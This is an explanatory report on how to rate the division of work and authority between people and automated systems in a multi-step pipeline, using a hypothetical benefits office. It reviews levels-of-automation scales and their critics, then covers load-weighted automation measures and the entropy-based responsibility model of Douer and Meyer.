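In this office, 900 claims take one route through the pipeline and 100 take another with different agents, so a single profile has to merge the two routes. Averaging the decision levels gives (900 × 8 + 100 × 4) ÷ 1,000 = 7.6, which describes none of the claims. Averaging also treats the levels as quantities, which the National Research Council had warned against.

Claims can also move backwards. If the caseworker asks for a missing payslip, the claim returns to the records system, and the new document might lower its score below the threshold. The scoring system would then take the case away from a person who was already working on it.

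A slower loop appears if the office retrains the scoring system each year on the caseworker's verdicts. Her decisions then become information for the machine, but only for claims that the old version flagged. If the old version always missed some type of false claim, the new version has no examples of that type marked as false to learn from. An assessor who rated the office on a single day would see a person deciding every flagged claim, but would miss that, over several years, the machine selects the cases it learns from and the person labels them.

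### Doing the work and having authority over it

The payment system stops payments but is not authorized to settle anything. The manager handles no claims, yet can change the outcome for hundreds of people by moving the threshold. The caseworker can release any flagged claim, but she cannot call up an unflagged one or change the threshold.

The ten-level scale mixes work with authority. Narrowing the options, at the lower levels, is work, while approving or vetoing, at levels 5 and 6, is an exercise of authority. This does little harm with a single pilot, who usually both does the remaining work and has the right to refuse the machine's advice. In a pipeline, one person may do the remaining work while another has that right, or the people with authority may do none of the work.

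*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) puts automation and human control on separate axes. This improves on a single scale, where more automation always means less human control. People who use cameras and elevators know how automated these devices are but still think of themselves as operating them. An airbag is highly automated and leaves no time for human control. Playing the piano involves a lot of control and little automation, and a land mine is low on both.

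But Shneiderman's second axis measures human control without specifying whose. The manager has considerable control over all 1,000 claims, the caseworker has control over 100, and the claimants have none until they appeal. The same office would therefore get a different rating on that axis for each of them.

### The wider argument about levels

Researchers were criticising levels of automation well before anyone had to rate work shared among several people and AI systems. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) objected to the older practice of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at", then assigning tasks accordingly. They argued that deciding "who does what" cannot work as a method, because automation changes the nature of people's work and forces them to adapt their skills. They thought it was more pressing to ask how to get people and machines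 to work together.

In the benefits office, giving the machine 900 claims changed the job of reading the other 100. The caseworker used to read every claim, most of them ordinary, and now she sees only suspicious ones. After a year she may have a weaker sense of what an honest but untidy claim looks like, and she needs that sense to judge the claims she still reads.

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, published a report on autonomy in military systems. As Shneiderman quotes it, the report called levels of autonomy "unproductive" as the scientific basis for a development plan. A drone can steer itself while a person decides where to point its camera, so it may be at several levels at once, and those levels can change during a mission. A scale of machine independence also encourages engineers to improve the machine rather than its coordination with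 people. The report prompted Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues to describe what they considered common misconceptions in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. In 2018 Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich proposed an alternative. According to Kaber's summary, designers start from how people and machines will depend on each other and use that to decide what to automate.

Canellas and Haga apply the same criticism to cars. At SAE level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver must watch the road and take over immediately if needed. They compare this to a two-person team in which only your teammate has the instructions, you may have to finish the job without warning, and any failure is entirely your fault. Their article is an opinion piece written to change a regulator's mind, but they can point to research going back to the 1950s on how badly people monitor things for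 long periods.

Kaber himself collected many of the objections in a 2018 paper that opened a special journal issue on the subject. One objection, quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, was that levels "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes". He still wanted to keep levels and add detail about how each one affects people's performance, workload and awareness in normal and abnormal conditions.

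Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detail would help. They cite a working group of the US aviation regulator, which found that several airlines had based policies on a fixed hierarchy of cockpit automation levels and then abandoned it. Pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit a single ranking. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop on oil and gas drilling where a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful and nobody said yes. The workshop is weak evidence, but the airlines had tried the idea in daily operation.

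### What Sheridan and Wickens reply

Thomas Sheridan, who devised the ten levels with William Verplank, has partly agreed with the critics. Shneiderman quotes him as saying in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than he expected. Canellas and Haga quote his contribution to the 2018 issue, where he wrote that levels were never "a prescription for designing automation" and gave the driving levels as an example that did not suit its context. On this view, the levels are terms for describing designs, and critics are wrong to fault them for failing as a design method.

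Christopher Wickens defended more of the original programme in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), arguing that simplifying the trade-off model in some respects and elaborating it in others could answer some of Kaber's concerns. NASA slides contain one simplification, which reduces the four stages to two, one for assessing the situation and one for deciding and acting. Kaber's summary mentions an elaboration, which is to account for sudden changes in how people respond as automation increases. One such change is the jump in the disadvantages of automation between information analysis and decision selection, described in the previous section.

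These replies meet several of the objections when there is a single operator. Dekker and Woods objected that dividing up tasks ignores what automation does to the person who remains, and the lumberjack claim is a prediction about that effect. Whether the prediction holds for experienced professionals is a separate question. In a cockpit full of separate devices, an assessor can give each device its own profile instead of forcing them all into one order.

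The replies help much less with a pipeline. Suppose the manager raises the threshold so that the scoring system flags 50 claims instead of 100. The caseworker has the same screen, kind of summary and right to disagree, so her decisions stay at level 4. The scoring and payment systems work as before. Because no agent's profile has changed, the degree of automation as Wickens and colleagues define it has not changed, and their model predicts no effect. Yet 950 claims now go through without anyone looking at them, and the caseworker has half as much to do.

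Their model also assumes that somebody is there to take over when the automation fails. If the scoring system starts giving low scores to false claims, the caseworker sees fewer flags, but she would also see fewer if claimants had become more honest. She can't tell which has happened, even if she is aware of the cases on her desk and skilled at judging them.

Sheridan's more modest reading does not help here either, because even when the levels are only a vocabulary, we need to specify whose work they describe. Neither reply answers the objection about responsibility. In a car there is at least one obvious person to hold responsible, and Canellas and Haga show how readily manufacturers have blamed the driver after fatal crashes, fairly or not. A wrong refusal in the benefits office might come from the caseworker's judgement, the manager's threshold, the vendor's training data or another agency's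 records, and knowing that the decision step is at level 4 does not help us tell which.

Two other responses to Kaber come closer to the problem. According to Kaber, John Lee proposed analysing networks of agents because a piece of automation always depends on what the agents around it can do. Jamieson and Skraaning ran into the problem while working out how crews should run highly automated nuclear plants. They had to decide whether operators should deal with many automated agents separately or through one that represents them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should handle those exchanges. They found no useful guidance on either question in the research on levels of automation. The benefits office faces a similar choice on a smaller scale, because someone has to decide whether the caseworker can query the records system herself or only read the scoring system's summary.

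## How can a pipeline be rated stage by stage?

Some published methods have a separate scale for each stage but assume one person and one machine. Others track several agents, or separate the work from the authority over it, but do not divide the work into the four stages. By combining these methods, an assessor of the benefits office can build most of the table they need, which lists who does the work at each stage of each step, who can stop it and how many claims it affects.

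### Scales for each stage

Kaber and Mica Endsley first published their set of levels in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They divided a task into four functions (monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it) and assigned each to the person, the computer or both. This gives 81 possible combinations, of which they named ten. At the level they called "decision support", the person and the computer both monitor and generate options, the person selects one, and the computer carries it out.

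Entries like these are easier to check than a number, because an assessor can watch who does the work. However, "both" covers a wide range. A stage gets this entry whether the computer generates one of ten options or nine of them. The mixture also matters for results. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, performance was worse when people and computers generated options together than when either did it alone. Because "human" means the single operator, a caseworker and her manager would get the same entry.

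NASA engineers built a more detailed scale while planning software to manage a spacecraft's flight. *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy* (Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, 2003) defines eight levels for each of four functions, observe, orient, decide and act, which are named after John Boyd's military account of decision-making. These functions closely match the four stages. The scale describes every level of all four functions, while the 2000 model described levels only for decisions.

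For example, at level 4 of "observe" the computer displays all the information and highlights what is relevant, while at level 5 it displays only what passes its filter. The scale therefore gives different levels to highlighting, which leaves a person access to the raw data, and filtering, which does not. Proud and colleagues caution that a 5 for acting does not involve the same costs or training as a 5 for orienting.

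To choose a level, they wrote a questionnaire with 35 questions for each function. Half of the questions estimate the highest level that users would trust, and half estimate the level with the best balance of costs and benefits. The designer takes the lower of the two. If users would trust at most level 3 and level 6 has the best balance, the function gets level 3 unless testing and training raise people's trust. In the first results, functions used during launch tended to be more automated than those for other phases of flight, which makes sense because launch leaves little time to react. Decision functions tended to have the lowest levels. NASA later created FLOAAT, a tool for rating individual functions, for its next crewed spacecraft. *Methodology for prototyping increased levels of automation for spacecraft rendezvous functions* covers the tool's use for rendezvous.

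European researchers developed a third scale for SESAR, the programme to modernise Europe's air traffic management. Luca Save explains in *Not all or nothing, not all the same* (2014) that the ten-level scale needed a lot of adaptation to work for anything but decisions. He and Feuerberg had published full definitions of the new scale's levels in 2012, after classifying 26 automated functions on the ground and in aircraft. Their matrix has five levels above fully manual for information acquisition, five for analysis, six for decisions and eight for actions.

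One of their entries is the collision-avoidance system on airliners, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Pilots normally disconnect the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre themselves. Airbus connected the system to the autopilot, which flies the manoeuvre instead. In the European matrix, the decision stays at C4 in both versions, while the action goes from D2 to D6. It does not reach D8 because the crew still monitors the manoeuvre and can take over. On the ten-level scale, the same change would probably look like a jump from level 4 to level 7, as if the machine had taken over a decision it was already making.

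All three scales rate one automated function at a time, so an assessor needs a list of functions first. *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* explicitly breaks a task into subtasks before rating each stage. In a pipeline, the list must also include the agents who perform the subtasks.

### When one agent acts and another answers for the result

In *Requirements for effective function allocation*, Feigh and Pritchett (2014) divide the work of a team of human and automated agents into taskwork, which the team must do to reach its goals, and teamwork, the coordination needed because the taskwork is divided. Each agent must be able to perform each of its functions, and also all of them together, including the teamwork. A caseworker might judge any one of 100 claims well but not have time to judge all 100 while also chasing missing documents and explaining her decisions to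 the payment team.

Some of this extra work arises when one agent has the authority to carry out a task but another is responsible for the outcome, a mismatch David Woods identified in 1985. The responsible agent needs information about the outcome, has to monitor the agent doing the work, and may have to intervene. A list of who performs each task leaves out this extra work. Pritchett, Kim and Feigh included such mismatches among the measures they proposed in 2014 for comparing ways of dividing work.

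Suppose the manager of the benefits office must answer to auditors for overpayments. The scoring system sends 900 claims to payment, and 20 of them are false. To find out whether the system misses false claims, the manager needs somebody to read a sample. A random sample of 45 would contain one false claim on average, but would contain none about 35 per cent of the time. Even this weak check adds almost half as much reading as the caseworker already does. An assessor who looked only at the scoring system would count all that reading as work the office saved.

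The result may also be nobody's responsibility. Ian Sommerville's *Models for responsibility assignment* lists six weaknesses in how organisations assign responsibility, and the first is a critical task assigned to no agent. In the benefits office, checking the unflagged claims could easily be such a task, because the caseworker never sees them and the manager may assume that the vendor tests for missed cases.

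### Who may change the work

Research teams that use AI systems have a similar problem, because labels such as "critic" or "planner" describe what an agent does but not what it may decide. An AI critic might find a serious flaw in an experiment but have no power to stop it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) therefore maps each activity to the actor who performs it and, separately, to whoever has authority over it. In its entry for Co-Scientist, a system that proposes scientific hypotheses, specialised AI agents generate and rank the hypotheses, and a human scientist selects which ones to test in experiments.

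In this mapping, authority applies to specific actions. A person may be allowed to approve an experiment but not to stop it later, or to reject a result but not to reassign the work. The mapping is conceptual, and Zheng and colleagues have not tested it in real research.

They also distinguish formal authority from effective influence. An agent that controls which options a decision-maker sees can influence the decision without having the right to make it. A person's approval is substantive only if they can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for more checks and actually override the recommendation. Otherwise the approval is a formality, and the person may get the blame for something they could not control.

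Herrmann (2026) describes an example of this in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*. He studied predictive maintenance, in which AI systems warn of faults in machinery before it breaks down. Some people he interviewed imagined a workflow where the AI system detects a problem and proposes a repair, and later steps book the staff and order the parts. A supervisor would approve each move to the next step, and so could in principle stop the process at any point. But the plant operators expected that someone overseeing a series of workstations would lack the experience that comes from daily maintenance, and Herrmann thinks the monotony could lead the supervisor to trust the system too much.

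How finely a person can intervene also matters. Save describes two versions of a tool that helps air traffic controllers put arriving aircraft in order. One showed roughly how many minutes an aircraft should gain or lose, and the other specified its speed and when it should start to descend. Controllers preferred the first because they could choose how to gain or lose the time. If they could not follow the second version's instructions exactly, they could only ignore them. The caseworker has the same problem if she can enter only "stop" or "pay".

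### Who chooses the route

Orchestration, the choice of which agent does what and in what order, should be recorded separately. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) classifies a business process by who carries out its activities and, separately, by who orchestrates it. A person, a rule-based system or an AI agent can fill either role. A detective who runs an investigation is still its orchestrator when she uses a database to search for criminal records and an AI system to look for patterns in digital evidence.

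The benefits office could choose the caseworker's 100 claims in three ways, with the same summaries each time. A supervisor could pick them each morning, the office could send every claim that scores above the threshold, or an AI agent with the goal of reducing overpayments could choose which claims to send to the caseworker, which to pay and which to hold back until the claimant provides a payslip. The caseworker's step is at level 4 in all three cases. But only the supervisor can explain the choice of a claim from personal judgement, and only the threshold lets anyone work out in advance how the office will treat a given score.

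The classification by Dumas and colleagues does not show how work is split within an activity. When a machine fills in the data and an employee registers the invoice, they count the activity as manual because the main actor is a person. The four stages are still needed to show that the machine did the information acquisition. Their paper sets out a position and an architecture, so it does not measure whether assessors apply the categories consistently.

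### A procedure for rating a pipeline

The methods above can be combined in six steps.

1. Choose one type of case, such as a new claim for a benefit, and fix the boundary by deciding where the pipeline starts and ends. Write down which agents this leaves out.
2. List the steps in order, including every point where cases take different routes.
3. Make a row for each of the four stages within each step. Merge rows when their entries would be the same, and split a row when cases on different routes need different entries.
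4. For each row, record who performs the work, who can change or stop it in a particular case, who set its rules beforehand, whether the next agent sees raw data, and what share of cases takes this route.
5. Wherever the routes divide, record whether a person, a fixed rule or an AI agent chooses between them.
6. For each possible outcome, name who answers for it and check whether that person appears among those who can change or stop it.

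The table's rows come from the four-stage model, and their breakdown into subtasks comes from GALA. The performer column follows Endsley and Kaber but lists particular agents instead of "human" and "computer". The column for who can change or stop the work uses Zheng and colleagues' concept of authority, limited to the case in hand. The table records orchestration separately, following Dumas and colleagues, and the last step applies the idea of a mismatch between authority and responsibility.

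The raw data column adapts the NASA scale, which records what the computer displays to its user, to the handoff between any two agents. The other two columns are new. Zheng and colleagues treat changing a rule as another action that someone must have authority over, but they do not ask who set the rules before the case arrived. Herrmann's interviews suggest why this matters. Managers in one company wanted to let only a few "key users" adjust the maintenance system, partly because they feared that staff would change its thresholds to get less work. The operators thought the key users would know too little about the equipment. The share of cases has no counterpart in any of these methods, which describe routes but do not count how many cases take each one. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

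The right level of detail depends on the purpose. Zheng and colleagues recommend enough detail to distinguish the decisions that matter while keeping different arrangements comparable. For the benefits office, reading a record and copying it into a form can share a row. Flagging a claim and not flagging it need separate rows, because different people can reverse each decision.

### The benefits office, filled in

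The case is a new claim, rated from when it arrives until the office pays it or holds the payment. This leaves out the clerks in other agencies who entered the data and any later appeal. A few entries need facts not yet given, so we assume that the office's IT staff chose the databases to search and configured the payment system, that the law and office guidance tell the caseworker when to stop a claim, and that the vendor's developers designed the summaries.

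| Step and stages | Who performs it | Who can change or stop it for this claim | Who set its rules beforehand | Does the next agent see raw data? | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather details: all four stages | Records system | Caseworker, by asking for a document, but only for flagged claims | IT staff | Yes | 100% |
| Score: acquisition and analysis | Scoring system | Nobody | Vendor's developers | No handoff | 100% |
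| Score: decision to flag, and sending the claim for review | Scoring system | Caseworker, by releasing the claim | Manager, through the threshold | No, only a summary | 10% |
| Score: decision not to flag, and sending the claim to payment | Scoring system | Nobody | Manager, through the threshold; no record of who decided to skip a check | No, only an instruction to pay | 90% |
| Review: acquisition | Caseworker, from the summary | Caseworker, by asking for a document | Vendor's developers | No handoff | 10% |
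| Review: analysis, decision and action | Caseworker | Nobody else, short of an appeal | Law and office guidance | No, only "stop" or "pay" | 10% |
| Pay or hold, after review: all four stages | Payment system | Caseworker, through her entry | IT staff | Last step | 10% |
| Pay without review: all four stages | Payment system | Nobody | IT staff | Last step | 90% |

The routes divide at the scoring step, where a fixed rule, the threshold, chooses between them.

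### What one level hides

The decision step's level 4 rating in the table applies to only a tenth of the claims. For the rest, the entry for who can change or stop the work is "Nobody", so better judgement by the caseworker would reduce wrong refusals but not the overpayments among those remaining claims.

The caseworker's independence is limited even for flagged claims. Only the scoring system sees the full records before the decision. She decides whether to accept its flag using a summary in a format that the system's developers designed. If the office sent her the full records, the entry "only a summary" would change to "yes" and she could check the score against the evidence, but her decision would still be at level 4.

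The manager appears only in the column for who set the rules, so a list of the agents who handle claims would leave the manager out. That column also has a gap, because the office has no record of who decided to pay unflagged claims without a check. The gap is itself a finding, since nobody is in a position to notice when the original reasons for the decision no longer hold.

The higher threshold from the previous section changes the table, although it did not change any agent's stage profile. With 50 flagged claims instead of 100, the shares become 5 and 95 per cent, and all the other entries stay the same.

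Checking who answers for each outcome reveals two mismatches. The caseworker signs the refusals and can change them, so her authority and responsibility mostly agree, but she also answers for errors in the records or the summary that she cannot detect. The mismatch is larger for overpayments. If the manager answers for them, responsibility falls on someone who cannot stop any particular payment and receives no information about the claims that went through. Moving the threshold would affect only later claims.

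An assessor can also add numerical levels from one of the published scales. On the NASA scale for observing, the scoring system is at level 5 for the flagged claims, because the caseworker sees only what passes the filter. It is at level 8 for the other 900, because it gathers and filters the information without showing any of it to a person. The same software therefore has two levels on the same day, and the share of claims at each level shows how often that level applies.

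### The costs of rating this way

Filling in the table takes a lot of work. The benefits office has only four agents that handle claims, three of them programs, and its table still has 40 entries. An observer could fill in some of them by watching the office at work, but finding out who set a rule may mean reading contracts or interviewing people who have left. Proud and colleagues found that answering their 35 questions for many functions could be tiresome. Rating one function at each of the four stages requires 140 answers.

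Raters also disagree. Proud and colleagues expected personal bias and technical background to affect the answers, and suggested averaging the results of several people with a suitable mix of experience. They worded some questions so that "high" meant more automation and others so that it meant less, which makes it harder to steer the result. They had not calibrated the questionnaire, so a score of 5 did not necessarily correspond to level 5 on their scale, and the scores were useful mainly for comparing functions with each other.

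Averaging can hide what raters disagree about. On the NASA scale for acting, level 7 lets a person override the computer after it has acted, and level 8 allows no human involvement. For the 900 payments that go out without review, one rater might choose 7 because the office can reclaim an overpayment, and another might choose 8 because a reclaim happens months later and only if someone notices the error. An average of 7.5 would hide their disagreement about what counts as an override. Names cannot be averaged, so the assessor has to settle such disagreements. If the manager thinks the caseworker can ask for a claimant's full file and the caseworker thinks she can't, the simplest test is for her to try.

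How often people use their authority is useful evidence of whether it is real, but does not settle the question. The caseworker released 10 of the 100 flagged claims, so she sometimes disagrees with the system. If she had released none, the cause could be a very accurate system, a summary with too little detail for her to dispute the flags, or a daily quota of claims to finish.

A pipeline that changes from day to day is the hardest to rate. *Designing by Degree* criticizes the usual scales because they fix the division of authority in advance, and the experts who evaluated its alternatives preferred patterns of teamwork that mix levels. An office that adjusts its threshold every month can date its table and update the shares. This does not work if AI agents choose the route for each case. Dumas and colleagues describe arrangements where agents pass work directly to one another or pick tasks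 for themselves, so nobody can list the steps beforehand.

Process mining software, which analyses the event logs that business systems keep, can fill in some of the table afterwards. It can work out which routes cases took and compare them with the intended process. Logs with enough detail would also show who performed each step and what share of cases took each route. They would not normally show who could have stopped a step but did not, or who wrote the rule behind it. Zheng and colleagues propose that research teams keep a lasting record of assignments, decisions and authorisations alongside their findings, and an office could keep a similar record for claims.

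Another option is to rate the limits on how the pipeline may change, such as which agents may take on which stages and which decisions must always go to a person. A table of these limits stays valid as the routes vary, but it shows only which claims a person is supposed to see. The logs are still needed to find out how many a person did see.

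## Can the ratings be combined into one number?

The table for the benefits office has 40 entries, too many for a director who wants to compare several offices or the same office before and after a change. Averaging the levels is the simplest way to summarize them, but the result is misleading. Researchers have proposed two better measures, one based on how much of the work the machine does and the other on how far its output determines the result. Neither can replace the table, because each leaves out something the other measures.

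### Why averaging fails

The stage profiles 9-9-1-1 and 5-5-5-5 both average 5, but they describe different splits of work. In the first, a machine gathers and analyses almost all the information, and a person decides and acts with little help, relying on information she can hardly check. In the second, the machine does a moderate amount at every stage, and the person is partly involved throughout.

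The National Research Council's warning against treating levels as quantities applies here, because any other rising series of numbers would label the levels equally well. If an assessor relabels level 5 as 7 and leaves 1 and 9 alone, the order of the levels stays the same, but the second profile now averages 7 while the first still averages 5. Relabelling level 5 as 3 makes the first profile look more automated, so the comparison depends on an arbitrary choice of labels.

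Levels at different stages are not on the same scale either. In the European air traffic matrix, for example, level 5 is the highest for acquisition but three levels below the highest for action.

Finally, a plain average gives each stage the same weight. In the single-operator experiments, automation did more harm when it moved from analysis to decisions, so one extra level probably matters more at some stages than at others. Onnasch and colleagues' meta-analysis used a measure called degree of automation, which avoids these problems by only ranking systems. But it cannot rank these two profiles, because each has the higher level at some stage.

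### Weighting tasks by their load

Wei, Macwan and Wieringa (1998), in *A Quantitative Measure for Degree of Automation*, proposed a measure that uses tasks instead of levels. TU Delft's *Cyber Ergonomics Degree of Automation*, a set of lecture slides, gives the formula:

Weighted degree of automation = load of the automated tasks ÷ load of all the tasks

The result ranges from 0, when a person does everything, to 1, when the machine does everything. Adding and dividing loads makes sense because loads, unlike levels, are quantities.

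The weights can come from task demand load or task mental load, according to TU Delft's *Cyber Ergonomics Mental Load*. Task demand load is the time a task requires divided by the time available for it. A task that takes 6 minutes and has a 30-minute deadline has a demand load of 0.2, whoever does it. An analyst can work out this load from a task analysis or a simulation. Task mental load is how demanding the task is for the person doing it. Researchers estimate it from performance, bodily signs or the person's own ratings.

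In the benefits office, the scoring system settles 900 of the 1,000 claims and flags the other 100. If every claim has the same load, the weighted degree of automation is 900 ÷ 1,000, or 0.90. If a flagged claim takes three times as long to check as an ordinary one, the degree is 900 ÷ (900 + 300), or 0.75, so the assessor has to measure the loads rather than guess them. With equal loads, raising the threshold so that the system flags only 50 claims would increase the figure from 0.90 to 0.95. The agents' stage profiles don't show this change.

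Wei and Wieringa, in *Transition Behavior of Mental Load and Performance When Automation Level Changes*, tested how closely the measure tracks people's experience. Six students controlled a simulated system of 12 linked subsystems, some of them automatic. The weighted degree of automation depended on how many subsystems were automatic and which ones. Mental load fell as the degree rose, and the researchers fitted a straight line to the averages.

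However, the fit was loose, explaining 57 per cent of the variation between five averages. Students rated their mental load at 69.5 when the degree was 0.67 but at 48.5 when it was 0.70. Performance improved as the degree rose from 0.17 to 0.53 but hardly changed from there to 0.85.

The students' mental load also depended on their recent experience. In one session, the degree fell suddenly from 0.85 to 0.17 when several automatic controllers stopped. The researchers estimated the mental load over the next three minutes at 98, compared with 73 when students had worked at 0.17 from the start. The students knew in advance which controllers would stop and when, so a real failure could well be harder.

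The formula also counts each task as either manual or automatic. A flag that the caseworker may accept or reject is neither, so the assessor has to split the work into smaller tasks until each one fits a category. More importantly, the formula measures how much of the workload is automated, which can differ from how much influence the software has over decisions. If software drafts every letter and fills in every form while a person decides every claim, the office could still score 0.8.

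### Entropy and the human share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) measure influence by starting from the outcomes. They distinguish role responsibility, the duties a person must answer for, from causal responsibility, how much the person actually contributes to what happens. A person can have a great deal of role responsibility but very little causal responsibility.

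Their model builds on the four stages. It has variables for the information the machine collects, its analysis and the action it selects, and matching variables for the person. A final variable, Z, is the action the whole system carries out. In the benefits office, Z is paying or stopping a claim.

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

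H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and its unit is the bit. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If one outcome happens nine times in ten, a guess will usually be right, and the entropy is only 0.469 bits. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once another variable is known. It is 0 if an observer can predict exactly what will happen from the machine's output, and it equals the original uncertainty if the output doesn't help the observer predict at all.

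The human share is the fraction of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when everything about the machine's part is known:

Resp(Z) = H(Z given the automation's variables) ÷ H(Z)

It equals 0 if the machine's variables completely determine the outcome and 1 if the outcome is independent of them. The model assumes no random faults inside the system, so any remaining uncertainty must come from the person.

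### The human share in the benefits office

The calculation for the office takes three steps, using the flag as the machine's output.

1. The office stops 90 of 1,000 claims, so the probability that it stops a claim is 0.09. The entropy of the outcome, H(Z), is −(0.09 log₂ 0.09 + 0.91 log₂ 0.91), or 0.436 bits.
2. For the 900 unflagged claims, the outcome is certain, so no uncertainty remains. For the 100 flagged claims, the caseworker stops nine in ten, which leaves 0.469 bits. Flagged claims are a tenth of the total, so the conditional entropy is 0.1 × 0.469, or 0.047 bits.
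3. The human share is 0.047 ÷ 0.436, or about 11 per cent.

The caseworker signed every refusal, but only 11 per cent of the uncertainty about which claims the office would stop depended on her. The scoring system resolved most of the uncertainty by choosing which claims she would see.

The result changes with her behaviour, though not always in the direction one would want.

| What the caseworker does | Claims stopped | H(Z given the flag) | H(Z) | Human share |
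|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops 90 of the 100 flagged claims | 90 | 0.047 | 0.436 | 11% |
| Stops each flagged claim on a coin toss | about 50 | 0.100 | 0.286 | 35% |
| Stops every flagged claim | 100 | 0 | 0.469 | 0% |
| Stops only 10 of the 100 flagged claims | 10 | 0.047 | 0.081 | 58% |
| Stops 90 flagged claims, plus 10 of the other 900 | 100 | 0.126 | 0.469 | 27% |

The measure captures how much a person influences the outcome, not how good her judgement is. A caseworker who tosses a coin has more than three times the share of one who reads each summary carefully. A caseworker who stops all 100 claims has no share, whether she signed without reading or checked each one thoroughly and found that the system was right every time.

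The last row shows the effect of letting the caseworker call up unflagged claims. If she stopped 10 of the 900, her share would rise from 11 to 27 per cent. The increase is this large because the flag would have predicted payment for all 10 claims.

The threshold also affects the share. If the system flagged 50 claims and the caseworker still stopped nine in ten, her share would be about 9 per cent.

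The 11 per cent is an upper limit, because the calculation uses only the flag. Douer and Meyer's general formula also includes the machine's other variables, such as the exact score, and extra information can never increase conditional entropy. If the 10 claims the caseworker released were the 10 with the lowest scores among those flagged, anyone who knew the scores could have predicted all her decisions. Her share would then be 0, even if she had reached every decision on her own. The formula cannot separate a person's judgement from the machine's influence when the two agree because both responses depend on the same facts.

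### When the machine is better at the task

Douer and Meyer demonstrate the measure on a simplified weapon system. A machine detects objects and classifies each one as a target or not. An operator, who has separate information about the object, then decides whether to engage it and can always overrule the machine. The analysis shows how the share varies for an ideal operator, who knows how reliable the machine is and makes the best use of both sources. It does not describe how real crews behave.

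The human share depends mainly on how well the operator and the machine can each tell targets from other objects. The researchers call this ability sensitivity and measure it as the distance, in standard deviations, between the average readings for the two kinds of object. In their example, a fifth of the objects are targets and the operator always makes the final decision. The human share is below 20 per cent when the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, and close to 0 when it is more than three times the operator's. The share is close to 100 per cent when the machine's sensitivity is less than a third of the operator's.

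When the operator and the machine are equally sensitive, the operator's share is 40 to 60 per cent if both are good at the task and 60 to 80 per cent if both are poor, since a poor machine adds little to what the operator already knows.

The human share also depends on whether the operator and the machine have the same priorities. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the human share is less than 10 per cent if both weigh the possible mistakes alike. It rises to 40 or 50 per cent if the operator's threshold for engaging is more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's, because the operator has good reason to doubt advice based on different priorities. Similarly, a caseworker who cares mostly about honest claimants will overrule more flags if the manager of the benefits office cares mostly about overpayments. A high human share can therefore result from a badly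 chosen threshold.

The share is the same whether the operator has to approve each engagement (level 5 on the ten-level scale) or can only veto it (level 6), because the same information leads to the same choice. But this holds only if the operator has time to choose. The model doesn't account for time, and a veto that expires after ten seconds could give a slow or distracted operator much less influence than a required approval.

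### Computed, measured and perceived responsibility

People do not use information perfectly, so *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's predictions with people's behaviour. Sixty students played quality inspectors. They judged from the length of a rectangle whether it stood for a sound or a defective item, with a red or green light from a classification system to help them. The lengths of sound and defective items overlapped, so the students could not be sure of their judgments.

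The researchers varied the overlap to make the task harder for half the students. Every student worked with a weaker system, which was right 69 per cent of the time, and a stronger one, which was right 87 per cent. Afterwards, students rated their own contribution with each system, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 7. They calculated the measured share from the students' choices, using the same formula as for the prediction.

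| Student's ability | System's ability | Computed share | Measured share | Perceived contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | High | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The order of the measured shares matches the prediction, but one value is far off. Students with low ability and a strong system should have relied almost entirely on the light, but they kept nearly half of the influence. Their combined sensitivity was 2.0, while the system's alone was 2.3, so they would have done better by ignoring the rectangle and following the light. The researchers believe these students kept too much influence because they overestimated their own ability.

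In a second experiment, 30 students did a task at which they had low ability, with help from two systems that had high ability. One system had a suitable threshold. The other had one so cautious that it flagged about 65 per cent of the sound items as well as nearly all the defective ones. The model predicted a human share of 12 per cent with the first system and 73 per cent with the second, and the measured shares were 43 and 85 per cent. As predicted, the students took back control when the threshold was unsuitable, but they again kept too much influence when it was suitable.

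Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the correlation between the computed and measured shares was .98. That figure compares averages, not individual students, and a correlation can be high even when the predictions are consistently too low. The model was good at predicting which arrangement would give people more influence, but worse at predicting how much more. The task, judging rectangles, was also far simpler than reading benefit claims.

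Students' ratings of their own contribution also correlated strongly with the measured shares (r = .94). However, a further analysis suggested that the ratings depended more on how good students thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. A caseworker's own account of her influence is therefore useful evidence, but the office should check it against its records.

People who only watch a task may judge the human share of responsibility less well. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) had one participant do a task with an automated aid while another observed. The two gave similar estimates of the human share overall, but those doing the task tended to blame bad outcomes on the system rather than on their own limits, while observers gave too little weight to what the system could do. Douer and Meyer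 warn that managers may blame users who were right to trust a system. This could easily happen in the benefits office if an auditor sees only the caseworker's signature on a wrong refusal.

### What the model assumes

The formula needs the probabilities in last month's records to still apply this month. But claims change with the economy, caseworkers learn, and managers move thresholds. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at different times to see whether it becomes stable. If the office changed its threshold halfway through the year, it should calculate a share for each half, because a figure for the whole year would mix two arrangements.

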